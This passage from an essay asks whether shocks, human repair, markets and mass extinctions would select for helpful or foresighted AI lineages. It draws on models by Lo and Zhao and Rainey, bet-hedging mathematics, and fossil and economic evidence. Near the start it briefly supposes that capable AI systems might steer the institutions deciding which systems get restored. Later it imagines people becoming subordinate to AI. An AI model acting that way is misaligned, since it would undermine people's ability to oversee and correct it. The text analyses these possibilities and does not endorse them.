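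To see how demanding the conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values. The shock probability ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the cost of helping from 2% to 50%, and the helpful share that people need from 10% to 90%. With no self-repair and no rewards in normal times, selection favoured some helping in 7.9% of the combinations and enough to meet people's needs in 2.4%. Adding a bonus worth 20% of a normal generation's yield raised the 2.4% to 36.4%. With self-repair at a tenth of human capacity and no bonus, the share of combinations in which selection favoured no helping rose from about 92% to 95%. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose, and nobody has good data on how often shocks of this kind occur. Still, they suggest that the need for rescue alone seldom leads selection to favour enough helping, even when AI depends on people completely.

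A more basic uncertainty is whether people would reward the right behaviour. Brennan and colleagues stress that matching what people reward counts as alignment only if people reward appropriate conduct. After a blackout, a bank will probably first restore the system that handles its payments, whether or not that system has been good for anyone else. A fraud ring will likewise restore its fraud software. Selection would then favour systems that serve whoever controls the repairs, which could be quite different from helping people in general.

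Lo and Zhao also leave out strategy. More capable systems might foresee how people will decide what to restore and adjust their behaviour accordingly, or they might try to influence the institutions that decide. The model shows how helpful behaviour could spread without any planning by AI, so it leaves open whether planning would strengthen or destroy the effect.

### If people and AI became one evolutionary unit

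In Lo and Zhao's model, people and AI remain separate populations that exchange services. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers a closer relationship, in which a person and an AI system reproduce together and selection acts on the pair. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes a later article in which Rainey and Michael Hochberg compare this relationship to the origin of complex cells, when two independent microbes combined into a single organism. One of them became the mitochondrion, which supplies our cells with energy.

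Reproducing together matters because it ties the partners' interests to each other. Rainey illustrates this with an experiment on communities of red and green bacteria, which look yellow when the two are equally common. Every two days, the experimenters chose 30 of 60 communities and used each one to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to yellow, the mixture survived because selection between communities overcame the advantage of green bacteria within them.

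People and AI could become a unit of this kind without changes to human genes. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have a personal AI device and to copy its contents onto a device for each child. Each child and their AI would then resemble the parents and their AIs, and the more successful combinations would become more common. He expects selection to make people and AI increasingly dependent on each other, until the law is no longer needed. He also worries that a government or religious group could use such a system to shape what people believe.

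This arrangement would avoid some of the problems in Lo and Zhao's model. An AI system would benefit from helping its own human partner because the two would succeed or fail together, so people wouldn't have to work out which systems deserved rescue. But the partnership would have to remain stable from one generation to the next, and today people change AI products freely while companies replace the underlying models for everyone at once. AI can also go through dozens of generations during a single human one. In the bacterial experiment, selection between communities was strong enough to overcome many rounds of cell division, but the experimenters discarded half the communities every two days, and nothing in ordinary family life selects between households that harshly.

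Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, accepts that current AI falls short of such a merger. Large language models persist and change through retraining, and they may affect which people thrive, but they don't reproduce as part of a human–AI pair. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* says that such combinations would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation before selection could act on them as units. Besides inherited devices, Rainey considers AI lineages that reproduce by themselves and later partner with people. These partners could still have conflicting interests, as partners in nature do, and would need some way to restrain each other.

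This kind of selection might begin sooner among businesses than among families. Companies compete but rarely produce new companies that resemble them. If a company's routines, training methods and decisions were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy that system into a new office and hire new people to work with it. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and business that produced the most successful copies. Rainey thinks such businesses would probably select, train and keep workers according to how well they complied with the AI's routines. Copying businesses in this way seems more plausible in the near term than a law about children's devices, since companies already have a reason to copy whatever works.

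A shared fate would not guarantee people a good position. The parts of a new kind of individual typically lose much of their independence, as mitochondria did when they lost most of their genes and came under the nucleus's control. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can influence AI by choosing which systems to repair. But workers who can't earn a living without the company's AI might have to repair it whatever it did.

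## When anticipating a shock is worth its cost

In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage can survive a shock it didn't anticipate because people restore some of its copies afterwards. This complicates the common argument that disasters select for systems that can anticipate them. Whether anticipation or another defence spreads depends largely on how much each slows the lineage's growth in generations without a shock.

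### Ways to survive a shock

| Way of surviving | What a lineage gives up in normal times | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Sensors, data and computing power, plus growth lost to false alarms | A shock with no warning sign, or a warning that comes too late |
| Toughness | Some growth by every copy, for example to pay for sturdier hardware | A shock stronger than the design allows for |
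| Mixed designs | Growth by the copies that are ready for a shock | Copies that all behave alike |
| Dormancy | Growth by the idle copies, some of which decay | A shock that outlasts the stored copies |
| Spare copies elsewhere | Storage, and lower returns in worse locations | A shock that reaches every location |
| Outside repair | Services or payments that keep the repairers willing | A shock that also disables the repairers |

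Toughness, mixed designs, dormancy and spare copies are all forms of bet-hedging, because they slow a lineage's growth in good times whether or not a shock follows. Prediction lets a lineage use these defences only when it needs them and grow at full speed the rest of the time. It doesn't replace them, because a system that knows a power failure is coming still needs a battery or another site to move to.

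One defence can also reduce the need for another. *Delayed germination and dispersal in desert annuals* describes a model of plants whose seeds can wait in the soil or spread to new ground. In the model, the more the seeds spread, the larger the share that should germinate immediately, and even the low levels of spreading realistic for such plants have a large effect on that share. An AI lineage with copies in several countries could likewise keep fewer idle backups, and it would benefit less from forecasting a local power failure.

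### Seeds that survive drought without predicting it

*Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen, 1966) models an annual plant whose seeds can germinate or stay dormant. A seed that germinates in a good year produces many new seeds, but one that germinates in a dry year may produce none. A dormant seed produces none that year but will probably survive to the next.

Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, give the long-run growth rate for a simple version in which plants produce no seeds at all in dry years. If g is the chance of a good year, q the share of seeds that germinate, Y the number of new seeds per plant in a good year and V the share of dormant seeds that survive, the rate is:

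g × ln[(1 − q)V + qY] + (1 − g) × ln[(1 − q)V]

The share of seeds germinating each year that maximises long-run growth is q = (gY − V) / (Y − V), or zero if that is negative. Law and Xue use a yield (Y) of 4 and a survival rate for dormant seeds (V) of 90%. If half of all years are good (g = 0.5), about 35% of seeds should germinate. The population doubles in a good year and falls to 58% of its size in a dry one, so it typically grows by about 8% a year. If every seed germinated, average offspring per seed would rise from 1.29 to 2, but, as Rees (1994) points out, a plant type without dormancy dies out in the first year that reproduction fails. If no seed ever germinated, the population would shrink by 10% a year.

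The seeds in this model have no information about the coming season, but a lineage needs only roughly the right share of dormant seeds. Selection can produce that share because lineages with the wrong one grow more slowly. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, treat an inherited rule of this kind as information about the environment stored in the population. Here the stored information is about how often droughts come, which is much easier to acquire than information about when the next one will come.

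Some bacteria survive antibiotics in the same way. Most cells grow normally, while a few switch at random into a dormant state that protects them from the drug, without having to detect it first.

A perfect forecast of the coming year would still help the plants. All the seeds could germinate in good years and stay dormant in dry ones, and the population would grow by about 90% a year instead of 8%. Real seeds do respond to temperature, humidity and the number of seeds around them. But Law and Xue note that organisms need resources to build sensors, and that conditions may have changed by the time an organism has responded.

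### How much a forecast can add

In *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) define the fitness value of a cue, such as the first spring rain, as how much a lineage's long-run growth rate rises when it makes the best possible use of the cue. This is also the most growth the lineage can lose to getting the cue without ending up worse off. They proved that this value can't exceed the information the cue carries about the environment.

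The measure of information comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon. Uncertainty about whether a shock will come is greatest when its probability is 50% and disappears when the answer is certain. For a shock with probability p, it is:

H = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

The information in a cue is the average amount by which seeing it reduces H. It ranges from zero for a cue unrelated to the shock to H for a perfect forecast.

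The reason growth and information match is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose copies that are ready for a shock leave successors only if it comes, and all other copies leave successors only if it doesn't. A lineage that keeps a share x of its copies ready will grow more slowly than one that always guesses right, and the difference in their long-run growth rates is:

−p × ln x − (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

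Probability matching, with x equal to p, minimizes this loss, which then equals H. A perfect forecast removes the whole loss, and a partial forecast reduces it by the amount of information it carries. The number of successors a well-matched copy leaves doesn't change the advantage of forecasting over hedging, because a good hedger and a good forecaster gain equally from it.

If being unprepared is not always fatal, a forecast is worth the same or less, because mistakes matter less. In the seed example, the limit is a doubling of the typical yearly growth factor, but perfect knowledge raises it by only 76%, because a seed that stays dormant in a good year usually survives, though it misses that year's chance to reproduce.

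The proof assumes that every member of the population faces the same conditions and sees the same cue, and that conditions and cues are independent across generations. It also assumes that the lineage can divide its members among the available types in any proportion and that it is large enough for those proportions to hold in practice.

For a shock with a 2% probability, H is about 0.098. In a stretch of 50 generations with one shock, the best hedger in the extreme case loses 2% of its potential growth in each of the 49 normal generations and 98% in the shock. A lineage that forecasts perfectly without giving up any successors ends up about 135 times as large as the hedger. If forecasting reduces its successors by 5% in every generation, it still ends up about 10 times as large, but at 12% it ends up less than a quarter of the hedger's size. The two lineages break even at about 9%.

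Real forecasts are worth less than perfect ones. Suppose a warning system catches four out of five shocks and gives a false alarm in one normal generation out of twenty. Because shocks are rare, about three quarters of its alarms are false. The system can add at most 0.036 to the long-run growth rate, so a lineage can benefit only if maintaining the system reduces its successors by less than about 3.5%.

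The first small gain in foresight may be the most worthwhile. In the model from *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025), each additional unit of information increases fitness, but by less than the one before. A crude alarm that needs few resources could therefore spread even where an elaborate forecasting system would not.

The comparison assumes that the hedging lineage keeps close to the right share of its copies ready. If the right share is 2%, a lineage that keeps 1% ready loses only about 0.004 per generation, but one that keeps 10% ready loses about 0.051, and even an imperfect forecaster might beat it.

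### When foresight is worth more

The limit increases quickly as shocks become more common:

| Chance of a shock per generation | Most that a perfect forecast can add to the long-run growth rate | Largest share of successors worth giving up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 0.098 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.325 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 50% |

A system gains more from foresight if it can foresee several kinds of shock. If an AI lineage faces five unrelated dangers, each with a 2% probability, forecasts of all five could be worth up to 39% of its successors. A general forecasting ability might therefore be worth having where five specialised alarms would not. It might also have other uses. If a company already runs a capable model to predict demand for its products, asking it about power failures takes little extra computing power. This seems to me the best reason to expect foresight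 in AI systems.

Foresight also helps more when hedging is difficult. With the growth figures for types A and B in the earlier example, and shocks in 2% of generations, a perfect forecast would add 0.051 to the growth rate of a lineage that could mix the two designs, but 0.090 to that of a lineage that had to choose one for all its copies. AI lineages may often be unable to mix designs, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same choice. In the extreme case used to derive the limit, a lineage that can't mix dies out the first time it chooses the wrong design. It would do better with a perfect forecast, however much that slowed its growth, as long as it still grew.

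Small lineages can also die out because none of their copies happens to be ready for a shock. If a lineage has only 40 copies and each has a 2% chance of being ready, there is a 45% chance that none of them is. A single shock can then end the lineage, however well it would have done on average. Rivoire and Leibler point out that equations for average population size leave out this kind of extinction. An AI system that exists in only one copy, such as a custom-built controller for a power station, can't hedge by varying its copies, so it would have to rely on prediction, toughness or somebody to repair it.

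In some populations, hedging happens by accident. Rivoire and Leibler show that when individuals make their own random errors in reading the environment, a signal can add more to the population's growth rate than the information any one individual gets from it. Suppose a signal about a 2% shock is wrong 1% of the time. If all copies share the same error, the signal adds at most 0.077 to the growth rate. If each copy makes its own errors, the signal can add 0.088, because about 99% of copies read it correctly in every generation and the whole lineage is never wrong at once. Each copy then does best by trusting its own reading. An AI lineage would get this benefit if its members used different sensors and models, but not if it consisted of thousands of identical copies reading the same forecast.

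### Shocks without precedent or warning

Selection can't favour predicting a shock, however terrible, if nothing observable beforehand is related to it. Even if there is a warning sign, lineages that can read it gain nothing until a shock arrives. Suppose one lineage devotes 1% of its resources to watching for asteroids, and none comes within a thousand generations. It will then be about 23,000 times smaller than an otherwise identical rival that didn't watch for them. If an AI generation lasts three months to a year, a thousand generations take 250 to 1,000 years, which is very short compared with the time between large impacts.

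Memory helps only if past conditions help predict future ones. Law and Xue simulated seeds whose chance of germinating could depend on their age. Dry spells in the simulation lasted about five years, so rain was more likely after a seed had been dormant for several years, and populations grew faster when germination depended on age. The more years of dormancy the seeds could register, the faster the population grew, up to roughly the length of a dry spell. When each year's weather was independent of the last, a seed's age did not help predict rain, and the best strategy was again a constant germination rate.

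Some shocks to AI systems have this kind of pattern. Attacks on a software flaw often come in waves after somebody publishes it, so a system that remembers the first attack can prepare for the next. It can't prepare this way for a completely new kind of failure.

An agent can still foresee an unprecedented event by reasoning. People can calculate the orbits of asteroids, although none of our ancestors survived an impact by doing so. The abilities involved, such as mathematics and careful observation, had other uses. An AI system selected for scientific research might similarly work out that a type of shock was possible before one had ever happened. Selection for research, rather than selection by the shock, would then explain its foresight.

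### Predicting rivals

Competition makes prediction useful for longer, because rivals respond to a lineage's defences. An attacker who learns that a lineage keeps 2% of its copies on isolated servers can target those servers first, so the lineage has to guess the attacker's next move. Each change of tactics makes old forecasts less accurate, so the lineage has to keep making new ones.

Economists have studied a related question for decades, which is whether markets select for people who understand them. Economists had assumed that managers maximise profits, and critics objected that managers don't know enough to do so. Armen Alchian gave an early reply in 1950. According to Econlib's summary, he argued that the surviving companies would be those whose managers came close to maximising profits "by luck or by design". Athenarium's *Uncertainty and the guide to action* quotes him as writing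 that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary".

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes Alchian's criterion for survival, which is actual profit, no matter what reasoning led to it. In this account, a company is much like one of Cohen's seeds. If a hundred restaurants choose their menus at random, those still open in five years will tend to be the ones that happened to suit local tastes.

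### Which traders take over a market

The market selection hypothesis goes further and holds that traders with accurate beliefs will gain wealth at the expense of other traders, until market prices reflect the accurate traders' beliefs. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows how this can work in a simple market that resembles a betting exchange.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a shock in each period, and traders can buy one asset that pays out if the shock comes and another that pays out if it doesn't. Every trader reinvests the same fraction of their wealth and divides it between the assets in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is. The price of the shock asset is then the average of the traders' beliefs about the chance of a shock, weighted by their wealth. Anna correctly believes that the chance is 2%, while Ben believes it is 1%. When a shock comes, Anna's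 wealth doubles relative to Ben's, because she put twice as large a share into the shock asset. When no shock comes, her wealth falls by about 1% relative to his.

On balance, Anna gains about 0.4% on Ben per period, so the ratio of her wealth to his doubles roughly every 177 periods. Against a trader who puts the chance of a shock at 0.1%, the ratio would double about every 17 periods. Lineages that keep the wrong share of copies ready suffer the same losses, because dividing copies between designs is mathematically the same problem as dividing wealth between assets. A trader who considers a shock impossible, and so buys none of the shock asset, loses everything when one comes.

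If all traders are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, the share of wealth held by traders with correct beliefs approaches 100% and prices become correct. If nobody is right, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with nearly all the wealth, and prices stay wrong. This can make the market less accurate than it was. Suppose Ben starts with two thirds of the wealth and Carl, who believes the chance is 4%, has the rest. Their errors cancel out, and the price implies the correct chance, 2%. But Ben is slightly closer to the truth by the relevant measure, so he gradually acquires Carl's wealth, and the price drifts towards 1%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when only the most accurate trader survives market selection, the market loses the benefit of opposite errors.

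Patience matters as well as accuracy. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The discount factor measures how much a trader values consumption in the next period compared with this one, and in the example it is also the fraction of wealth the trader reinvests. The error is the average growth per period that a trader loses because of mistaken beliefs. Any trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually has almost nothing left to consume.

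If Ben reinvests 96% of his wealth and Anna only 95%, he gains about 1% on her per period through saving and loses 0.4% through his mistaken belief, so he takes over the market. Anna would also fall behind if she started out with Ben's belief and had to spend 1% of her wealth per period on research to correct it, because the correction would gain her only 0.4% per period.

Tastes, including how much a trader dislikes risk, don't appear in the index. When traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event, the trader with the lower index comes to value an extra unit of consumption more and more relative to the other trader, without limit. Because total consumption is limited, the lower-index trader must eventually consume almost nothing. Caution affects how that trader's consumption falls but doesn't prevent the fall. Blume and Easley do assume that everyone values an extra unit very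 highly when they have almost nothing.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that the result can also fail when markets are incomplete, meaning traders can't insure against or bet on every relevant event. Tastes can then affect who survives, and accurate traders won't necessarily win. The result may fail, too, if the economy as a whole grows too quickly, because consumption then has no fixed limit that would drive out the weaker traders.

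Both conditions are doubtful for AI. A lineage can't buy a contract on every flaw that might appear in its software, and the supply of computing power has been growing fast. The theory therefore applies better to AI systems that trade in financial markets than to AI lineages in general, although the trade-off between accuracy and reinvestment probably applies to both.

Blume and Easley find that, in complete markets, selection favours traders who learn from evidence using Bayes' rule over those who stick to a mistaken belief, provided that the truth is among the possibilities the learners consider. Among these learners, selection favours those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate. An AI trader that considered thousands of possible patterns could therefore lose to a simpler one that considered only a few, as long as those few included the right pattern.

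In *The Market Organism*, the chance of each event never changes, so once an accurate trader owns nearly everything, better forecasting brings no further gain. If rivals changed their behaviour, traders would have to keep competing to forecast well, because beliefs that were accurate last year might be wrong today. But a good forecast may give only a brief advantage, since other traders can infer some of what the forecaster knows from market prices without doing the research themselves.

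## What mass extinctions and recessions have selected for

In theory, foresight spreads only when it helps a lineage more than it hurts, and a tough or well-placed lineage may do just as well without it. Extinctions and recessions provide a rough test, because biologists and economists can compare what survived with what didn't.

### Clams and snails at the end of the Cretaceous

About 66 million years ago an asteroid hit the Earth, and the extinction that followed killed every dinosaur except the birds. In work published in 1986 and extended in *Mass extinctions and macroevolution* (2005), the palaeontologist David Jablonski looked at what had protected clams and snails before the impact and whether it still protected them afterwards. He compared genera (groups of closely related species) using fossils from the Gulf and Atlantic coasts of North America.

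In ordinary times, the genera that lasted longest tended to have three or more species, with at least half of those species each spread over more than about 500 km of coast. Neither trait made a measurable difference to survival in the mass extinction. Genera were more likely to survive it if they had a wide range as a whole, even if each of their species lived in a small area, such as a dozen local species on the coasts of different continents.

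Burrowing clams also lost an advantage during mass extinctions. For 140 million years before the impact, their genera had lasted longer than genera living on the surface of the seabed, and the median durations differed by 50%. But the two kinds suffered about equally in each of the last three mass extinctions. In the Late Cretaceous, several groups of snails and sea urchins had separately evolved larvae that don't feed on plankton. These larvae neither helped nor harmed them in the extinction, and more groups evolved such larvae afterwards. The shock seems to have interrupted this trend without changing its direction.

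Jablonski calls this "nonconstructive selectivity". Survival wasn't random, but it depended on features that had little to do with what natural selection had refined in normal times. He also warns that a trait can seem to affect survival only because it tends to occur with another trait that does. Among bryozoans, which are tiny animals that live in colonies, those with complex colonies died out more often in ancient mass extinctions, but they also had smaller geographic ranges, which may be why they died out more often.

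Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023) tested the effect of geographic range on a much larger scale in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, using 6,562 genera from five classes of marine animals and correcting for gaps in the fossil record. A wide range protected genera in all five classes in ordinary times. During mass extinctions the protection weakened in every class, and it was no longer detectable in trilobites or in two classes of brachiopods (clam-like shelled animals). It remained detectable in clams and snails, so Jablonski's finding holds for the animals he studied but is less general than it once seemed.

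Mass extinctions also differ in which traits they select for. Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023) report in *Selectivity of mass extinctions* that the extinction 252 million years ago was hardest on animals with heavy shells and simple breathing and circulation, which fits evidence that the sea warmed, became more acidic and lost oxygen. In the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, the animals thought to be most sensitive to acid survived better than others. Even a lineage perfectly adapted to the earlier disaster might therefore have had no advantage in the later one.

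### Mammals after the asteroid

Biologists usually estimate intelligence in mammals and birds from relative brain size, which is brain size compared with what is expected for the animal's body size. Under an old rule of thumb, brain size rises with the two-thirds power of body mass, so if a mammal's descendants become eight times as heavy, their brains should become four times as large. If their brains only triple, relative brain size has fallen by a quarter, even though the brains are bigger.

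After the asteroid impact that ended the Cretaceous, mammals evolved larger bodies before they evolved larger brains relative to body size. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022) used CT scans to measure the brain cavities of fossil skulls. They added 34 new scans to existing data, 17 from the Paleocene (the first ten million years after the impact) and 17 from the Eocene (the next 22 million years). Brains grew in the Paleocene, but bodies grew faster, so relative brain size fell below its level in the age of the dinosaurs. In the Eocene it rose separately in several groups, including the first horses, whales, dogs and primates. Much of the growth was in the neocortex, which combines information from the senses.

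Bertrand and colleagues think that mammals at first did well simply by growing into the niches that dinosaurs had left empty, and that larger brains became worthwhile once those niches had filled and competition intensified. They also found that meat-eaters and omnivores ended up with larger relative brains than plant-eaters, and that the older, smaller-brained groups died out, both of which fit this explanation. However, they infer the role of competition from the timing, since nobody can directly measure how hard Eocene mammals competed.

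The study also doesn't show whether large brains helped mammals survive the impact, because it compares mammals from different periods rather than victims with survivors. Brains and bodies began to evolve faster around the time that placental mammals originated, which may have been before the impact, so the effect of the extinction is hard to isolate. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) suggests that large brains would probably have been a handicap after the impact because they need so much energy. This idea is plausible but untested. The skulls do show that mammals could prosper for millions of years after a catastrophe without evolving larger brains for their size.

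### The loss of the giant mammals

A more recent wave of extinctions, by contrast, appears to have favored mammals with larger brains. Between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, the world lost most of its largest land animals, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and a relative of the wombat that weighed about a tonne. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared the brain cavities of 50 mammal species that died out in this period with those of 291 living species.

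The survivors' brains were 83% larger than those of extinct species of similar weight. The difference fell to 53% after allowing for differences between orders (broad groups such as primates or carnivores), and to 14% after accounting for the whole family tree. The abstract gives only the two larger figures. The 14% figure seems the best guide to whether brain size itself mattered, because sloths and armadillos differ from monkeys in many other ways. Small-brained orders were also common in South America and Australia, where extinctions were especially severe and animals had no experience of human hunters.

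Body mass mattered most. A model that used only body mass and the family tree fitted the pattern of extinctions well, scoring 0.81 out of 1, and adding brain size raised the score to 0.84. The model with brain size also did clearly better on a standard measure that penalises extra variables, so the effect of brain size is probably real but fairly small.

Brain size had evolved no faster in the lineages that survived than in those that died out. Dembitzer and colleagues conclude that the survivors' brains had grown large for other reasons and then happened to be useful. Large brains may have helped the animals find distant water and pasture or learn to avoid people.

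*Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals* (Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 210 species. Those with relatively small brains were more likely to go extinct over 130,000 years. This is weaker support than it looks, since only 11 of the species had died out worldwide and some of the brain measurements came from Dembitzer's team. Brain size also didn't predict more recent, regional losses once Schowanek and colleagues removed species that had already disappeared.

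Studies of living mammals often find the opposite. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* reports that species with greater brain mass face a higher risk of extinction from farming, building, hunting and climate change. Large-brained species such as primates grow up slowly and have few young, so their numbers recover slowly from hunting. Schowanek and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible, because a survey of living species leaves out those that earlier pressures have already eliminated.

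The loss of the giant mammals is also a doubtful example of a shock in the sense used here. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the past population sizes of 139 living species from their genomes. Populations of 91% of the species shrank, and the timing fits the spread of modern humans better than it fits changes in climate. If people were the main cause, the giant mammals faced intelligent hunters who could respond to their behavior, which is much closer to competition than to an asteroid impact.

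There are signs of the same effect much earlier. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) found in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* that large carnivores died out faster over the last four million years as the brains of our ancestors and their relatives grew. Changes in vegetation also tracked these extinctions, so brain growth may not have been the only cause. Still, the finding suggests that one species' intelligence can help drive its competitors extinct, whether or not intelligence helps a species survive disasters.

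### Birds in changeable climates

Birds provide the best evidence on frequent shocks. According to the "cognitive buffer" hypothesis, large brains let animals cope with unexpected conditions by changing their behaviour, for example by trying a new food when the usual one runs out. In a study described in the Harvard Gazette's *big brains better for birds* (2007), Daniel Sol and colleagues compared death rates in 224 species and found that birds with larger brains for their size survived better. The comparison doesn't show whether they were better at coping with change or just better at everyday life.

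*Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero, 2017) tested this more directly, using decades of volunteer counts to measure how much the populations of 126 North American bird species fluctuated from year to year. Small-brained species had less stable populations where the climate was more variable, while large-brained species had fairly stable populations everywhere. The full statistical model, which also included traits such as lifespan and migration, explained only about 22% of the differences in stability.

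They then used the family tree of 1,288 non-migratory species to test whether large brains or variable habitats came first. Large brains were generally no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones, but lineages that already had large brains were more likely to move into variable habitats, or to persist where the climate became more variable. Parrots, for instance, seem to have evolved large brains without much exposure to harsh or changeable climates. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (2016), an earlier analysis of more than 1,200 species, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues had leaned towards the view that brains grew as birds entered more seasonal regions, though they did not rule out the reverse order. The two teams agree that large brains and variable climates go together, but not on whether variable climates produced the brains.

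Birds can survive even the harshest climates without large brains. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, found that birds that stay all year in places with severe, unpredictable winters tend to have either unusually large or unusually small brains, with hardly any in between. Some of the large-brained birds store food or switch between ways of finding it. The small-brained ones, such as grouse, have big bodies, eat twigs and conifer needles that are available all winter, and lay many eggs, so their numbers recover quickly after a bad year. Large-brained birds can't easily live this way, because their brains need better food and their chicks need longer care.

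Nearly all this evidence is correlational. One exception is *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, an experiment in which guppies bred for larger or smaller brains faced predators. Large-brained females survived 13.5% longer than small-brained females, while brain size made no detectable difference to males. The experiment gives some reason to think larger brains directly improve survival, but again the danger was an opponent rather than an environmental shock.

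### Did a changeable climate make us clever?

In the 1990s, the palaeoanthropologist Rick Potts proposed that human intelligence evolved in response to environmental shocks. In his "variability selection" hypothesis, repeated swings between wet and dry conditions eliminated lineages that specialised in one habitat and favoured those that could adjust to many. Potts and his colleagues cite evidence from Olorgesailie in Kenya, where smaller, more varied tools replaced large stone handaxes between about 500,000 and 320,000 years ago, as the climate and landscape became more changeable.

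The site has no layers from most of the transition, so it is hard to tell which change came first. Faith and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the ecological drivers of hominin evolution*, object more generally to inferring causes from events that happened at about the same time. The record of human evolution is patchy, and the climate swung so often that some swings will fall close to any important fossil or tool. The bird studies suggest that our ancestors may instead have become clever for other reasons and could then survive changes that wiped out their relatives. Human evolution happened only once, so we can't use the statistical methods that work on a thousand species of birds.

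### Do recessions remove the least productive firms?

Economists can measure a firm's competence more directly, by how much it produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. An old idea, often associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that recessions "cleanse" the economy by closing the least productive firms and freeing their workers to join more productive firms.

Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger (2016), in *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, used about three decades of US census data to test whether recessions shift jobs toward more productive employers, measuring productivity at manufacturing plants. In earlier recessions, jobs moved between employers faster than in normal times, and the movement favoured productive plants more. In the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, hiring fell so sharply that this movement slowed, and it favoured productive plants less than in earlier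 recessions.

One possible reason is that this recession came with a banking crisis. A productive firm that depends on loans can fail when banks stop lending, while a mediocre competitor with enough cash survives. The measure of productivity is also imperfect, because a plant that can charge high prices looks more productive than it is.

The pandemic was a more sudden shock, but governments supported firms on a huge scale. *Will Schumpeter Catch Covid-19?* (Cros, Epaulard and Martin, 2021) found that fewer French firms failed in 2020 than in 2019, though low productivity and high debt predicted failure much as before. *COVID-19, Productivity and Reallocation* (Andrews, Charlton and Moore, 2021) found that productive firms in Australia, New Zealand and the UK remained more likely to grow than unproductive ones. Both studies cover the early part of the pandemic, so they can't show which firms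 failed after the support ended.

### When brains help

Large brains seem to help most when individuals have time to notice a danger and respond. A bird can look for other food during a hard winter, and a deer that escapes one hunter can avoid the next. When the asteroid hit, an animal's survival may have depended far more on where it lived, what it ate and how much food it needed than on the size of its brain.

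The novelty of a danger seems to matter less than one might expect. Human hunters were new to the mammals of Australia and the Americas, yet larger-brained species apparently did better. How often a danger occurs may matter more, because a trait that helps only once in tens of millions of years has plenty of time to disappear in between.

This pattern is tentative. The asteroid, the ice-age extinctions and bad winters differ in many ways besides speed and frequency, and researchers studied them in different animals with different methods. Nobody has compared the brains of mammals that died in the asteroid's aftermath with those of similar mammals that survived. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether intelligence helps in a sudden catastrophe.

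### What carries over to AI

The finding about geographic range has a fairly close parallel in AI. A model family whose versions run in many countries resembles a genus with local species on several continents. Its range would protect it from local disasters, but much less from a flaw that all its versions had inherited. Similarly, a wide range protected sea creatures less when the whole ocean changed.

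Large brains in birds and ice-age mammals seem to have evolved mostly for reasons other than surviving crises, and then proved useful in them. The same could easily happen with AI, since general ability is already useful to companies in ordinary times.

Some of the disadvantages of a large brain don't apply to software. A clever animal usually grows up slowly and has few young, but a company can copy a large model about as easily as a small one, given enough hardware. Large models do still need more energy, so in a long power shortage a company might switch off its most capable model and keep a small one running, much as small-brained grouse survive the winter by eating twigs.

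The greatest difference between species and AI models is that extinction is permanent, while a company can store a model's weights and run the model again after the disaster. A shock can therefore remove a system from use without ending its lineage, and the system may return if someone wants to use it again.

Developers can also redesign systems between shocks. After a serious outage, engineers can find the cause and fix it in every later version within months, and their competitors can make the same change without suffering the outage. Resilience can therefore spread through AI systems much faster than it would through selection by disasters. It can also disappear quickly if managers decide after several quiet years that backup sites are a waste of money.

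AI lineages are more like firms than like mammals in that they can copy one another, change their methods and receive outside help. The Great Recession suggests that a good AI system could disappear simply because its owner ran out of credit. Its disappearance might matter more than the shock, because it would leave customers and computing power for others to compete over, much as the extinction of the dinosaurs left room for mammals.

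## Whether selection produces systems with goals

Survival alone is poor evidence that a system had goals, since clams, grouse and the small-brained mammals of the Paleocene survived hard times without planning for them. Some writers still expect selection to turn AI systems into agents with goals. They base this partly on mathematics and partly on what customers pay for, and researchers have begun to test the idea on models during training.

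### Thermostats, bacteria, chess programs and planners

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It does this well in both mild and icy weather, but it has no representation of what heating does. If someone connected it to an air conditioner instead, it would keep cooling a room that was already too cold.

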